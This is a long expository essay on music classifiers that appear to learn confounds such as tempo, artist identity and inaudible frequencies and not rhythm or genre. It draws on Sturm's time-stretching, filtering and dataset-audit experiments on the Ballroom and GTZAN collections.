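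In the last experiment, Sturm used the system to judge new rhythms. He generated random two-bar patterns for four drum sounds, dividing each beat into four and giving each position a one-in-four chance of a note. To test the system's model of the jive, he used instruments typical of jives, four-beat bars, a stressed bass drum at the start of each bar and tempos within the competition range of 168 to 176 BPM. The system labelled 447 of the 6,020 recordings with maximum confidence: 128 as jives, 122 as waltzes, 79 as tangos and 118 as one of the other four dances. Sturm heard hardly any resemblance between these recordings and the rhythms they were supposed to represent.

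This experiment is weaker evidence than the others. Random notes rarely form a good jive, so there may have been few or none among the 6,020 for the system to find. Also, a single expert judged the resemblance by ear. The experiment does show that the system can be completely confident without a jive pattern, but not whether it would recognise a real one. It also isn't clear evidence that the system learned tempo. A tempo rule could explain the many waltzes, since Viennese waltzes have similar tempos to jives and slow waltzes have about half, but it would not produce 79 tangos at 168 BPM or more.

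### Could the stretching itself be to blame?

Time-stretching software has to rebuild the sound, which can leave traces such as blurred drum strokes. If the system reacted to these traces, the collapse would have nothing to do with tempo. Sturm chose a program called Rubber Band to keep the loss of quality small, and checked several of the results by ear.

His other results are better evidence against artefacts than his listening. Changing the pitch with the same software also rebuilds the sound, and it had little effect even at 16%. Damage from processing would not explain why recordings became correctly labelled as they moved towards the usual tempo of their dance. The noise bursts needed no stretching, and the labels still followed their rate. Artefacts are therefore unlikely to explain a collapse within a 6% change in tempo. They are harder to rule out for the larger changes in the table,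 since a cha cha at 124 BPM has to become about 26% faster to reach 156. Stretching recordings and then returning them to their original length would test this, because it would keep the artefacts but restore the tempo.

A musician might also doubt that stretching leaves the rhythm intact. Honing (2007) reports evidence that performances do not sound equally natural after a change of tempo. Musicians who play a piece more slowly may not lengthen every gap between notes by the same proportion, so a stretched waltz may differ from one that a band plays at the slower speed. But stretching preserves relative timing exactly, and relative timing is part of Sturm's definition of a rhythmic pattern. A cha cha sped up by 3% may sound slightly odd, but its pattern would hardly become that of a tango.

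### A dataset with a weaker link between tempo and label

The experiments on Ballroom grew out of *A closer look at deep learning neural networks* (Sturm, Kereliuk and Pikrakis, 2014), which used time-stretching to show that the Ballroom score of a system of this kind appeared to come from the tempo confound. This did not explain why the method had won at MIREX in 2013, because MIREX used a different collection, the Latin Music Dataset. That dataset is about four and a half times the size of Ballroom, and professional dance teachers chose its labels.

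Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen (2015), in *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, rebuilt the winning system with the Latin recordings and stretched the test recordings. Changing the tempo by at most 6% again greatly lowered or raised the score, although tempo seems less strongly related to label in this collection than in Ballroom. They conclude that the system uses "low-level absolute time characteristics", meaning properties that depend on durations in seconds.

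This result extends the finding to another dataset, but it also limits what the stretching test can show. If a score collapses even where tempo predicts the label poorly, the collapse alone doesn't show a tempo confound. It may occur because the 800 delays are measured in seconds, which makes any rule the network learns depend on speed, including a rule about rhythm at particular tempos. For Ballroom, there is independent evidence that tempo predicts the labels, and the labels the system gives to plain pulses follow those tempos. For the Latin dataset, there is no independent evidence that tempo predicts the labels. Sturm says he cannot tell what cue the system uses there, and that nobody has yet shown it to have the musical knowledge its score suggests.

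The original contest score of 77.6% also needs some caution. *¿El Caballo Viejo?* notes that the organisers divided the recordings unevenly. Two of the parts used in the evaluation had no examples of two of the genres, and one of those parts had only one example of another genre. This affects how well the score measures success at the task as a whole, but does not explain the system's sensitivity to tempo.

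### Simpler models and newer recordings

The problem may also affect models much simpler than a large neural network. In *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, a longer version of their review, Sturm and Flexer (2023) describe seven such models, which they trained on 488 Ballroom recordings and tested on 210. The models got between 66% and 72% of the labels right. Sturm and Flexer reduced each recording to 13 numbers that summarise how strongly the starts of notes and drum strokes repeat at intervals between about a quarter of a second and four seconds. Two of the models are based on the typical spread of these numbers for each label. The other five choose a label by a vote among the most similar training recordings.

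Sturm and Flexer then stretched all the test recordings by the same amount, a simpler test than Sturm's search for the right change to each recording. With changes of no more than 15% in either direction, the accuracy of all seven models fell to a level not significantly different from random guessing. The confound can therefore affect models that are not deep networks. Sturm and Flexer did not include a pitch-shifting control, so blurred drum strokes may have contributed to the fall, but the control in Sturm's own experiment makes it unlikely that they account for most of it.

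These models may still use rhythm. Sturm and Flexer write that they rely, at best, on both tempo and rhythm. The numbers given to these models, like Pikrakis's profile, depend on durations in seconds, so stretching alters all the timing information the models receive.

The same models still correctly classified 62% to 68% of the Extended Ballroom recordings that have one of the eight original labels. This kind of transfer usually counts as good evidence that a system has learned something general, and here it does show that the models had not just memorized the details of their training recordings. The two collections share 343 tracks. If these were spread evenly over the split, about 240 of them were in the training set, which is only 7% of the 3,484 test recordings and too few to produce the result.

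The transfer to the newer collection does not show that the system recognizes rhythm, because both collections came from the same website. If the site's recordings of each dance, such as rumba, still keep to that dance's usual tempo, a rule based on tempo works as well as it did in 2004. Stretching the recordings, which weakens the link between tempo and label, did sharply lower the scores. Sturm and Flexer suspect that the newer collection has the same confound, but they leave the question open. Marchand and Peeters downloaded the tempos along with the recordings, so anyone could test how many of that collection's labels can be predicted from tempo alone.

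Training on the larger collection does not help answer the question either. When Sturm and Flexer trained and tested the models entirely within Extended Ballroom, accuracy rose to between 70% and 76%. More examples had made the models better at reproducing the website's labels, but the higher accuracy does not show which rule they used.

### Is tempo a legitimate cue?

Many dancers would say that none of this is a fault, because a rumba is slower than a quickstep and a program that uses the difference is using a real property of the dance. Sturm acknowledges that the competition rules seem to support this view, and quotes Dixon and colleagues as calling tempo one of the most important features for determining dance genre. He makes four replies to the dancers' view.

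Researchers separate tempo from rhythm in practice, as Dixon and colleagues did in their patterns. A claim that a system recognised one is therefore not automatically a claim about the other, but this separation does not show which of the two the labels stand for.

Sturm also argues that the competition rules do not define a musical style, and points to recordings in Ballroom that break them. These exceptions are weak evidence, because tempo still reproduces most of the labels. The cha chas from his first experiment are stronger evidence. The system called most of them tangos when they were at the edge of the tempo range permitted for a cha cha, so even someone who accepts the rules as a definition could hardly accept those answers.

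His third reply is that people who raise the objection are changing the goal after the fact. Dixon and colleagues created the dataset to study rhythmic patterns, so one cannot excuse a system's failure to recognise them by saying that the aim was to classify dances. This is a strong reply to anyone who presents a high score as evidence of rhythm modelling, as Pikrakis did. It fails against Gouyon and Dixon, who openly chose tempo in the same year that the dataset appeared. Since two of the dataset's creators were pursuing dance classification from the start, the history of Ballroom doesn't make rhythm the only proper task.

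Sturm rightly argues that the system would be of little use to someone who wants to find or compose music with the rhythmic patterns of ballroom dances, whatever its score. With 92% of its labels correct, it might still serve a shop that sells dance music at standard speeds. But if a dance teacher slowed a track by 5% for beginners, the label could change, even though the class would still be dancing a cha cha.

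The replies don't show that tempo is an illegitimate cue for naming a dance. But anyone who defends the score by appealing to tempo has given up the claim that the system recognises rhythmic patterns. Defining "Samba" as any music at 100 to 104 BPM could rescue the claim, as Sturm says, but few musicians would accept that definition.

### What a real waltz recogniser would score

The choice between these aims affects which systems survive a comparison. Sturm's imaginary waltz recogniser, which guesses among the six other dances, shows how much. Sturm scores systems by the share of each dance's recordings that they label correctly, averaged over the seven labels so that common dances don't count for more. This system gets all the waltzes right. For each of the other six dances, it is right one time in six. Its expected score is therefore

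(1 + 6 × 1/6) / 7 = 2/7,

which Sturm gives as about 28.5%.

A system that got all 52 waltzes in the test set right and about 26 of the other 154 recordings would classify 38% of the recordings correctly. This is higher than its average accuracy across labels, because waltzes are the largest group. The system that Sturm analysed classified 92% of the recordings correctly.

Stretching the test recordings changes which of the two systems scores higher. It does not alter the relative timing that defines a waltz, so the waltz recogniser should still score 2/7. Sturm searched for the small stretches that most lowered the other system's score, and these brought it down to 1/7, the level of chance. If the task were only to say whether each recording is a waltz, the waltz recogniser would get full marks at any speed.

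## What does a genre label ask a system to learn?

Anyone who can count beats can check whether a recording has the metre of a waltz, but there is no similar test for whether it is rock, because the word has no agreed musical definition. Much of the research on recognising genre from sound still relies on labels like "Rock" and "Pop". It is hard to say whether a system has missed the intended concept when that concept is unclear.

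### Accounts of genre

The simplest account treats a genre as a set of works with features in common. The philosophical paper *genres as individuals* gives the example of heavy metal, which one might define by heavy guitar sounds and a particular style of singing. A looser version requires only some of the features. *Genres as Practices* applies this to film noir, where a film is noir if it meets at least some of the conditions, and the more it meets, the more noir it is. If either account were correct and all the features were audible, a program could in principle learn a genre from recordings, much as it could learn a metre.

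The musicologist Franco Fabbri gave communities a larger role. In 1980 he defined a genre as a set of real or possible musical events that follow socially accepted rules, as Sturm (2014) reports in *The State of the Art Ten Years After*. Fabbri later described it more broadly as a kind of music that a community acknowledges for any reason. The rules need not concern sound. A community could require a certain drum pattern, or require performers to write their own songs or come from a certain city. *Spotify, Genres and the Illusion of Categorisation* quotes a similar view from Holt, who traces popular genres to people who shared codes for defining a kind of music and built a social network.

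Sturm objects that Fabbri still assumes a piece either belongs to a genre or does not, at least for a given community. Sturm prefers the account of John Frow, who writes about literature and describes genres as changing sets of rules that people use to approach, interpret and judge a work in a particular context, rather than as categories the work belongs to. For example, readers judge a text differently when they take it for a scientific article than for a newspaper column.

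Sturm concludes that any attempt to build a taxonomy of genres will fail because it leaves out the people and the context. This conclusion is too strong if the aim is only to predict what a particular group will call a recording, since researchers can choose the group and the context in advance. But they have to make that choice, and a label such as "Rock" does not show whose use of the word they had in mind.

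Genres may not all be the same kind of category. According to the summary in *Recovering Expert Critic-Sourced Network Adjacency between Musical Artists from Acoustic Distributions* (2026), Lena and Peterson examined 60 forms of American music and distinguished avant-garde, scene-based, industry-based and traditionalist genres. A list of ten labels may therefore mix names that a local scene gave itself with names that record companies use to sell music.

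### What a recording leaves out

Aucouturier and Pachet published the first review of genre recognition research in 2003 and described the task as extracting genre information automatically from the audio signal. Sturm counts them among the researchers who have called the task ill-defined. He cites them and Wiggins (2009) for the objection that a program that processes only sound ignores everything else that affects how people judge genre, such as how a company marketed the record or what the composer intended.

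A program that works from sound alone, however good, must give two identical recordings the same label. Suppose fans reserve a genre's name for bands that belonged to the original scene. A later band that copies the sound perfectly does not qualify, but the program cannot distinguish the copy from the original.

A genre label may rest on history that the sound does not contain and still be fairly predictable from the sound, because facts outside the sound often leave traces in it. Recordings from one scene may share a studio, a language or the production style of a decade, and a program can use these traces to predict the label. The traces are confounds, as tempo was for rhythm, because their correlation with the label may hold for existing records and fail for the next band.

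In *A Critical Survey of Research in Music Genre Recognition*, Green, Sturm and colleagues (2024) collect further difficulties from the few technical papers that discuss genre theory. Genres depend on their relations to one another and to social groups, and different groups understand the same genre differently. All of this keeps changing, so the label that listeners give a recording from 1980 can change even though the recording does not.

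### Ten labels without definitions

GTZAN, assembled by George Tzanetakis, is the public dataset that researchers have used most for genre recognition. It contains 1,000 half-minute excerpts, 100 for each of the labels blues, classical, country, disco, hip hop, jazz, metal, pop, reggae and rock. Tzanetakis and Perry Cook used it in a 2002 paper and reported an accuracy of 61%. Other researchers improved on this until about 2009, when the best scores stopped rising.

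According to Sturm (2013), in *The GTZAN dataset*, GTZAN became a benchmark for genre recognition because it was available, although it was not collected expressly for that purpose. It came without a list of artists and titles. Tzanetakis selected the music using criteria that Sturm calls unobservable, and Sturm treats each label as shorthand for whatever mix of criteria, possibly contradictory, went into the selection. A system trained on GTZAN is in effect learning to infer the criteria behind one person's choices.

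Hardly anyone had checked what those choices were. Among 100 publications that used GTZAN, Sturm found only five besides his own that indicated anyone had listened to any of it. One of the five reported that no artist seemed to appear twice. But Sturm identified 606 excerpts with an automatic music-identification service and another 313 by hand, and found 35 excerpts of Bob Marley under "Reggae" alone. The whole dataset has at most 329 artists, and all 100 blues excerpts come from nine of them.

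To see what each label covers, he collected the tags, or descriptive words, that users of the music website last.fm had attached to the same songs or artists. Many of the blues excerpts had been tagged as zydeco or cajun, two styles from Louisiana, and two zydeco musicians, Clifton Chenier and Buckwheat Zydeco, account for 24 of the blues excerpts. A system that had learned a textbook definition of blues might therefore reject music labelled blues in GTZAN. The disco excerpts also extend well beyond the dance music of the late 1970s, and many are tagged "80s", "pop" or "funk".

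### How many labels are wrong?

Without a definition of a genre, it is hard even to count the labelling mistakes. In his first audit, Sturm expected the country excerpts to have the usual features of country music, such as banjos, a "twang" in the singing and lyrics about hard times. On that basis he judged at least seven of the 100 mislabelled. He then dropped this approach, because the name of a category need not describe what its creator put in it.

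Sturm's 2014 method compares each excerpt with the rest of the dataset. It first finds the tags typical of each category, then adds up how strongly last.fm users applied those tags to the excerpt. "Johnnie Can't Dance" by Wayne Toups & Zydecajun is labeled "Country", but it scores 16 points for country and 150 for blues because GTZAN's blues category contains so much zydeco and cajun music. Sturm claims only that a system trained on GTZAN's blues excerpts might reasonably label the song blues, not that the song is blues.

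The method flagged 74 excerpts. Sturm attributed 20 of these to a lack of tags and two to bad tags, such as those on a Public Enemy song that users had tagged "glam rock" and "Symphonic Rock". This left 52 potential mislabellings. His 2013 version used the same source of tags but a different formula. He chose the formula's threshold partly because it recovered many of the errors he already knew about. This version found 93 mislabellings, of which he listed 59. The following counts compare the two lists excerpt by excerpt.

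| Label | Listed in 2013 | Listed in 2014 | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Country | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Disco | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Hip hop | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Jazz | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Metal | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| Pop | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Reggae | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rock | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 59 | 52 | 30 |

Some of the excerpts on only one list may be among the 34 that Sturm found in 2013 but did not publish. Even so, changing the formula gave the same researcher noticeably different lists from the same recordings and website. The formulas give the same result for cases like the two orchestral pieces by Leonard Bernstein under "Jazz". Their results differ most for rock, where the 2014 list has eight Led Zeppelin songs and the earlier one has two. Neither formula can settle whether a Led Zeppelin song is rock or metal, because that depends on how people use the words.

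The same excerpt of Queen's "Tie Your Mother Down" appears twice, labelled once as rock and once as metal. A system that gives both copies the same label can get at most one right.

### What the scores measured

The Queen excerpt is one of 50 exact repetitions that Sturm found in GTZAN. He also suspected that another 21 pairs of excerpts come from the same recording, and found 13 pairs that are different versions of the same song. Several excerpts have audible faults, and the last 25 seconds of one reggae excerpt are too distorted to be useful.

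Repetitions matter because one copy of a recording can end up in the training set and another in the test set, where the program only has to recognise it. Many excerpts by the same artist cause a subtler form of this problem. A program can learn how Bob Marley's records sound and label his other excerpts correctly without learning anything that applies to the rest of reggae.

Sturm measured both effects on five kinds of system. Three were simple methods, including nearest-neighbour, that all used the same measurements of the sound. The other two, SRCAM and MAPsCAT, were more elaborate and had reached about 83% on GTZAN in earlier tests. He trained every system on one half of the data and tested it on the other, first with random halves and then with halves that had no artist in common, a precaution known as artist filtering.

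Removing the repetitions from the random halves lowered the nearest-neighbour score from 63% to just under 60% and made little difference to the others. Separating the artists had a much larger effect, lowering the five methods' scores by between 7 and 25 percentage points and leaving both SRCAM and MAPsCAT below 56%. Part of the fall from 83% comes from training on half the excerpts instead of the nine tenths used in the earlier tests, but SRCAM still scored 22 points lower than it did with random halves of the same size.

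The ranking also changed, because MAPsCAT was significantly better than all three simple methods with random halves, but no longer significantly better than two of them with separate artists. Sturm's result shows that the faults in GTZAN helped some systems much more than others. This refutes the argument some researchers had used to defend comparisons on GTZAN, that every system faces the same faults. Earlier published scores therefore don't show which method was best, and nobody can correct them without rerunning the tests.

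It is less clear why the scores fell. The systems may have relied on the sound of particular artists or albums. Alternatively, each half of the blues category contained only four or five artists, which may be too few for any system to learn what blues recordings have in common. Either explanation undermines the claim that a high score on GTZAN shows that a system can recognise genres. Sturm also used only one artist-filtered split, made by hand, so another split might give a larger or smaller drop.

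SRCAM's mistakes suggest that it had not learned what classical music is, even though this was one of the categories in which it scored best after artist filtering. It labelled Willie Nelson's "My Heroes Have Always Been Cowboys" and a Led Zeppelin song as classical, and the first movement of Tchaikovsky's Sixth Symphony as rock. A listener who knew the genre would be unlikely to make these mistakes.

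### Labels from dance teachers

The Latin Music Dataset, on which Pikrakis's method won its contest, contains recordings that two professional dance teachers chose according to how people dance to them. Unlike with GTZAN, we therefore know who made the judgements and by what criterion.

But the criterion defines a different concept from the one the word "genre" suggests. If musicians and record companies call a song a bolero but dancers dance something else to it, the song is labelled according to what they dance. Tempo is a legitimate cue for such a label, as it is for the dance names in Ballroom, and a system could reproduce all the labels without learning what fans call the music.

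Under this rule, experienced dancers can settle a disputed label by saying what they would dance, whereas a dispute about GTZAN's rock category would have to go to Tzanetakis, who compiled the dataset.

### How far listeners and datasets agree

If people shared a clear concept for each genre, they would give most recordings the same label even without a written definition. *Recovering Expert Critic-Sourced Network Adjacency between Musical Artists from Acoustic Distributions* cites a 2010 experiment by Seyerlehner and colleagues, in which human agreement ranged from 26% to 71% in a scheme with 19 genres. Random guessing would be right about 5% of the time, so the labels clearly meant something to the listeners. But even at the highest level of agreement, more than a quarter of the answers differed.

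Genre labelling also varies between datasets. In a cross-collection evaluation, researchers train a system on one dataset and test it on another that uses the same labels. Bogdanov and colleagues published such tests for music in 2016. The same 2026 paper reports that genre classifiers transfer poorly between datasets with identical labels, and attributes this to annotators applying labels such as "Rock" inconsistently.

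A system may do poorly in such a test for at least two reasons. It may have learned a confound that exists only in the first dataset, such as the sound of a few artists. Or it may have learned exactly what the first annotators meant by "Rock", while the second annotators meant something else. To tell these causes apart, researchers could ask the first annotators to label some of the second dataset's recordings.

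Good transfer between datasets labelled by independent annotators would be stronger evidence than the transfer from Ballroom to Extended Ballroom, because it would occur only if the annotators shared a concept or the datasets shared a confound.

### Does disagreement set a ceiling on accuracy?

It sets one on how often a system can agree with listeners in general. Let p(y|x) be the share of listeners who would give label y to recording x. A system has to choose one label for x, and the best choice is the most popular one. Its agreement with a randomly chosen listener therefore cannot exceed

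the average over recordings of max p(y|x),

where max means the largest of the shares for that recording. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the recordings, and listeners split 60 to 40 between two labels on the other half. The ceiling is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%.

A system that always gives the majority's answer can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. On a disputed recording, it matches a randomly chosen listener 60% of the time. Two independently chosen listeners both pick the more popular label with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and both pick the other with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so they agree only 52% of the time. Over the whole collection, they agree 76% of the time. Exceeding human agreement is therefore not in itself a sign that a system is a "horse".

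The 80% ceiling does not apply when the test uses one person's stored labels. If that person always files zydeco under blues, a system can learn to do the same, and the calculation does not rule out a score of 100%. This may help explain why Bergstra and colleagues, quoted by Sturm, wondered in 2006 whether automatic methods had already become more efficient at learning genres than some people. A program trained on the dataset has seen hundreds of examples of how its labeller uses the genre names, while an ordinary listener has seen none and is marked wrong whenever their usage differs.

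Sturm estimated that a "perfect" system would score 94.8% on GTZAN. He assumed that its answers would match the tags instead of the stored labels on the 52 disputed excerpts, and that it would get everything else right. A system that scores 97% makes only 30 errors, so it must have reproduced the stored label for at least 22 of the disputed excerpts. Sturm infers that a system that scores above 94.8% might be worse than the perfect one. He also found that six published results close to 94.8% came from inappropriate evaluations.

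The estimate looks more precise than it is. It assumes that the 81 unidentified excerpts have correct labels, and that last.fm users are right whenever they clearly disagree with Tzanetakis. The 94.5% from the 2013 version does not confirm it, since the two figures are close only because the two lists of disputed excerpts have similar lengths.

### What researchers did with the criticism

Green and colleagues examined 560 publications on genre recognition, nearly all from 2013 to 2022, and compared them with 467 from an earlier survey by Sturm. GTZAN was still the most popular public dataset, appearing in 254 of the 545 publications that reported experiments, up from 100 of 435 in the earlier period. About 94% of the newer experiments had a system assign labels and compared them with the ground truth, and 449 reported accuracy.

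Of 250 publications that measured accuracy on GTZAN after Sturm published its faults, 188 did not mention them, perhaps partly because the dataset's original download page still had no warning in March 2022. Another 46 acknowledged the faults but essentially ignored or dismissed them, in some cases because so many other researchers used the dataset. GTZAN's popularity made it easy to compare new scores with earlier ones, but the comparison is useful only if the earlier scores measured the right thing.

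Researchers rarely engaged with the question of what a genre is. Only 36 of the 560 publications cited work on genre from the humanities or social sciences, and only 10 of those did more than cite it. Green and colleagues also looked at the reasons papers gave for studying genre recognition. They found that 155 papers mentioned applications for companies or listeners, and 103 pointed out that others had already worked on it.

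Some caution is appropriate because Sturm co-wrote the survey and wrote many of the critical works whose influence it measures. The survey leaves out research on automatic tagging, in which a system can give a recording several descriptions, and some specialists may have moved to that field. A count of publications also doesn't separate influential work from student exercises. But these limits hardly affect the finding that most papers reporting accuracy on GTZAN did not mention its known faults.

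More recent work has also tried targets other than genre labels. *Recovering Expert Critic-Sourced Network Adjacency between Musical Artists from Acoustic Distributions* tests how well measurements of sound recover the connections that expert critics draw between artists. The results varied substantially between genres, which fits the idea that sound unites some genres more than others. Critics' connections are also human judgements and may depend on history as much as on sound, but their source is known.

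### The case for undefined labels

People use genre names successfully without defining them. The essay *We Will Know Ourselves by Our Love* (2024), by a former Spotify employee, calls genres the vocabulary we use to understand and discuss music. A listener who searches for reggae wants music that other people would call reggae, and a definition might not help. Sturm also cites several researchers who found that genre is less arbitrary than its critics suggest, and others who still consider automatic genre recognition worthwhile.

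His own audit provides some support for this view. In nine of GTZAN's ten categories, the most common tag was the category's name. Thousands of last.fm users, who had never seen Tzanetakis's criteria, mostly used the words as he did. The exception was metal, and many of the listed mislabellings also involved the border between metal and rock. The audit depends on this shared usage, since undefined tags could reveal mislabelled excerpts only if they carried information.

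Search and recommendation systems should be judged by whether listeners find music they want. Accuracy is a poor substitute because it counts putting a Queen song in the wrong one of two plausible categories the same as putting Tchaikovsky under "Rock", though a listener would hardly notice the Queen error. A system that makes many errors of that kind could serve a music shop better than one that makes fewer but stranger mistakes.

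This defence works best for labels that people supply. Record companies already label much of their music, so a program is most useful for recordings that have no label yet, often by artists who were not in its training data. Artist filtering imitates that situation, and scores on GTZAN fell most when it was applied. The Spotify essay describes genres as communities of artists, listeners or practice, and argues that AI music will miss the point if it applies criteria of sound without reference to those communities, so it does not defend recognition from sound alone either.

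Researchers can also study how a genre label changes. *Inaccurate Prediction or Genre Evolution?* analyses 69,427 hip-hop, pop, rock and folk songs that appeared on a Chinese music platform between 2009 and 2019. Its author trained classifiers on songs from different years and used each one to predict the genre of all the songs. If a classifier trained on early hip-hop fails to recognise later hip-hop, the style may have changed, and the author uses such errors to trace a shift in the genre. A change in recording technique or in the platform's selection could produce similar errors, so someone still has to listen to the songs. The study does not need a fixed definition of hip-hop, because it examines how the music that people called hip-hop changed.

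## How can one test which concept a system has learned?

The time-stretching experiments by Sturm (2016) follow a procedure that also works for genre, and in principle for any classifier. The experimenter writes down the rules that could have produced the labels, such as "follow the rhythmic pattern" and "follow the tempo", then looks for inputs that these rules would label differently. If the collection has none, the experimenter makes some by changing only one property of a recording. The system labels every item before and after the change, and the experimenter compares both answers with what each rule predicts. The experimenter rejects any rule that predicts wrongly. If several rules predict correctly, the experiment does not distinguish between them.

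*Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of intervention. An experimenter can alter the sound, for example by time-stretching it, or change which recordings go into the training and test sets. Altering the sound lets the experimenter compare a system's answers on the same recordings before and after the change, but it can't change some properties, such as the fact that a recording is by Bob Marley. To control for the artist, the experimenter has to choose the recordings differently.

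### Rhythm and tempo in a two-by-two design

The typical cha cha and rumba bars contain the same five notes in a different order, and a drum machine can play either at any speed. Among the dances in Ballroom, the competition rules permit 122 BPM only for the cha cha and 106 BPM only for the rumba. Playing each pattern at each tempo gives four recordings.

| Recording | Changed from the original | Rhythm rule predicts | Tempo rule predicts |
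|---|---|---|---|
| Cha cha pattern, 122 BPM | Nothing | Cha cha | Cha cha |
| Cha cha pattern, 106 BPM | Tempo | Cha cha | Rumba |
| Rumba pattern, 122 BPM | Rhythm | Rumba | Cha cha |
| Rumba pattern, 106 BPM | Both | Rumba | Rumba |

A dataset like Ballroom mostly contains recordings like those in the top and bottom rows, where the two rules agree. The rules give different answers in the two middle rows, and an experimenter needs to test both rows. If the experimenter changed only the tempo, a system that labels everything "Cha cha" would look like a rhythm recogniser. A system that recognises each pattern only at its usual speed would look like a tempo rule in the same test, because slowing the music would change its answer. If the experimenter instead changed the pattern and kept the tempo at 122 BPM, the tempo rule would still answer "Cha cha", but this system probably would not.

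With real recordings the answers are rarely so uniform, so the experimenter has to count them. Suppose a system labels 60 cha chas, first as recorded and then after somebody has slowed them all to 106 BPM. These counts are invented:

| | "Cha cha" after slowing | Another label after slowing |
|---|---|---|
| "Cha cha" before | 38 | 17 |
| Another label before | 3 | 2 |

Accuracy falls from 55 in 60 to 41 in 60. Forty recordings were right both times or wrong both times, so they contribute nothing to the difference. Of the other 20, 17 got worse and three got better. If slowing made the system neither better nor worse overall, each of these 20 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 17 heads in 20 tosses is

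(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.0026 if the experimenter would have been equally impressed by a change in the other direction. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. It uses the fact that each recording serves as its own comparison, so differences between easy and difficult recordings do not blur the result.

The small probability shows that slowing the recordings affected the answers, but not which rule the system uses. The rhythm rule fails because it predicted that none of the 55 correct labels would change, and 17 did. The tempo rule also fails. All 60 recordings now have the same tempo, so a rule that used only tempo would give them all the same label, yet 41 are labelled "Cha cha" and 19 are not. The results are still consistent with a rule that combines tempo with another property, or with a system that uses only tempo but sometimes miscounts the beat.

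### Filters that listeners barely notice

Genre has no equivalent of relative timing that an experimenter could hold constant, but some changes to a recording clearly don't affect its genre. People recognise country music through a cheap radio as well as through good loudspeakers. *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition* (Sturm, 2012) used this fact to test SRCAM and AdaBFFs, which combines the votes of many very simple classifiers. The two systems had reproduced about 82% and 78% of GTZAN's labels, respectively.

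He took half a minute of "Big Balls in Cowtown" by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys, which both systems labelled as country. He split the sound into 94 narrow frequency bands, plus everything below 110 Hz, and switched the bands on or off. By choosing the right bands, he got AdaBFFs to give the song each of GTZAN's ten labels, and SRCAM to give it eight of them. He got similar results with a Megadeth song and several other recordings.

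Each system gave four of the labels, including disco and reggae, when the filters left most of the frequency bands on, but Sturm had to remove more of the sound to get the others. He also relied on his own ears to judge that nobody would mistake the filtered song for those genres. But even the first four labels are hard to reconcile with a system that recognises country music, since the musicians play the same notes on the same instruments throughout.

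Because one song provides little evidence about a system's score, Sturm (2014) extended the idea to whole test sets in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*. To lower the score, the experimenter filters the recordings that the system labels correctly and keeps the filtered versions that it gets wrong. They repeat this with new filters until the system does no better than guessing. To raise the score, they filter the recordings that the system gets wrong and keep the versions that it labels correctly, until the score reaches 100%. The music stays the same whether the score is lowered or raised. Sturm applied the method to three leading systems and concluded that they had achieved excellent scores without using musical knowledge.

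That conclusion needs some care, because the experimenter searches for a filter that works on each particular recording. Suppose a system gives the right label under 95% of all mild filters. If the filters act independently, the probability that at least one of 30 causes an error is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

After 45 filters, only about 10% of the recordings would still have the right label, which is chance level for ten genres. A system could therefore perform well under nearly every filter and still have its score fall to chance. In practice, the filters' effects on one recording would overlap, so the search would take longer.

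A listener who isn't confused by any mild filter would still score 100% however many were tried, so the test does show that the system's rule differs from whatever listeners do. It doesn't show how often the system would fail on a filter not chosen to trick it, or which property the system uses, since each filter changes many frequencies at once. In *On horses in MIR*, Sturm (2014) calls the method a "sanity test", which seems the right weight to give it, and adds that calling a system a "horse" is no insult.

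Filtering also matters in music emotion recognition. In *Evaluating Music Emotion Recognition*, Sturm identifies equalisation, the balance between frequencies, as a confound that standard evaluations cannot separate from the emotion in the music.

### What the systems found typical

Another approach is to have the system produce examples of what it has learned and ask people to judge them. Queen Mary University of London's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* compares the system to a professor who marks random pieces by naive composition students. Listeners then hear only the pieces that the professor considers perfect examples of a genre.

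For the 2012 version of this experiment, Sturm took 1,198 short loops of drums, guitars and other instruments from the music program GarageBand. He combined four at random, repeated each for half a minute, and had both systems label the result. About one combination in five met his threshold for high confidence, which for AdaBFFs was a stated probability above 99.9%. He then kept one piece per genre from each system, 20 in all.

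The listeners first had to label ten real excerpts from GTZAN, one from each genre, and a single error ended the test. The 20 people who passed then heard about ten seconds of each machine-selected piece and chose from the same ten genres. They agreed with the systems on an average of 1.85 of the 20 pieces, slightly below the 2 expected from guessing, and no listener agreed on more than four.

On at least two pieces, most listeners agreed with each other but not with the system. SRCAM's model piece of reggae had a loud banjo, and 90% of the listeners called it country. AdaBFFs's model piece of rock had a walking acoustic bass, and 70% called it jazz. The listeners were using the instruments consistently, which the systems evidently were not.

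The result is strong evidence that high confidence did not mean a recognisable genre, but weaker evidence about how the systems label ordinary records. Four random loops rarely make a convincing piece in any style, and listeners remarked that many of the pieces seemed to mix several genres. Neither system had a "none of these" option. Each system also had only one piece per genre, so one unlucky choice affected all 20 listeners. A fairer comparison would add pieces a musician assembled from the same loops, to check that the loops can make recognisable reggae.

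### Sound that nobody can hear

Filtering is more informative when the experimenter has a reason to suspect particular frequencies. In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar studied systems that had reproduced up to 91% of GTZAN's labels. These systems pass the sound through a bank of filters and measure how strongly each one responds. More elaborate versions add layers that measure how the responses fluctuate. Of the 85 numbers in the simplest version, 12 come from filters centred below 20 Hz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing.

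They came to this suspicion by first comparing a random split of GTZAN with one that left out 70 repeated or distorted recordings and put no artist in both the training and test sets. Scores fell sharply under the second split. The systems' learning method makes it hard to see which of the 85 numbers matter, so they instead trained a separate decision tree on each one. The trees' accuracy differed clearly between the two splits, especially for the bands near or beyond the limits of hearing. A tree that used only the 12 inaudible bands then labelled 60.4% of the recordings correctly under the random split, almost the accuracy that Tzanetakis and Cook had reported for their whole system in 2002.

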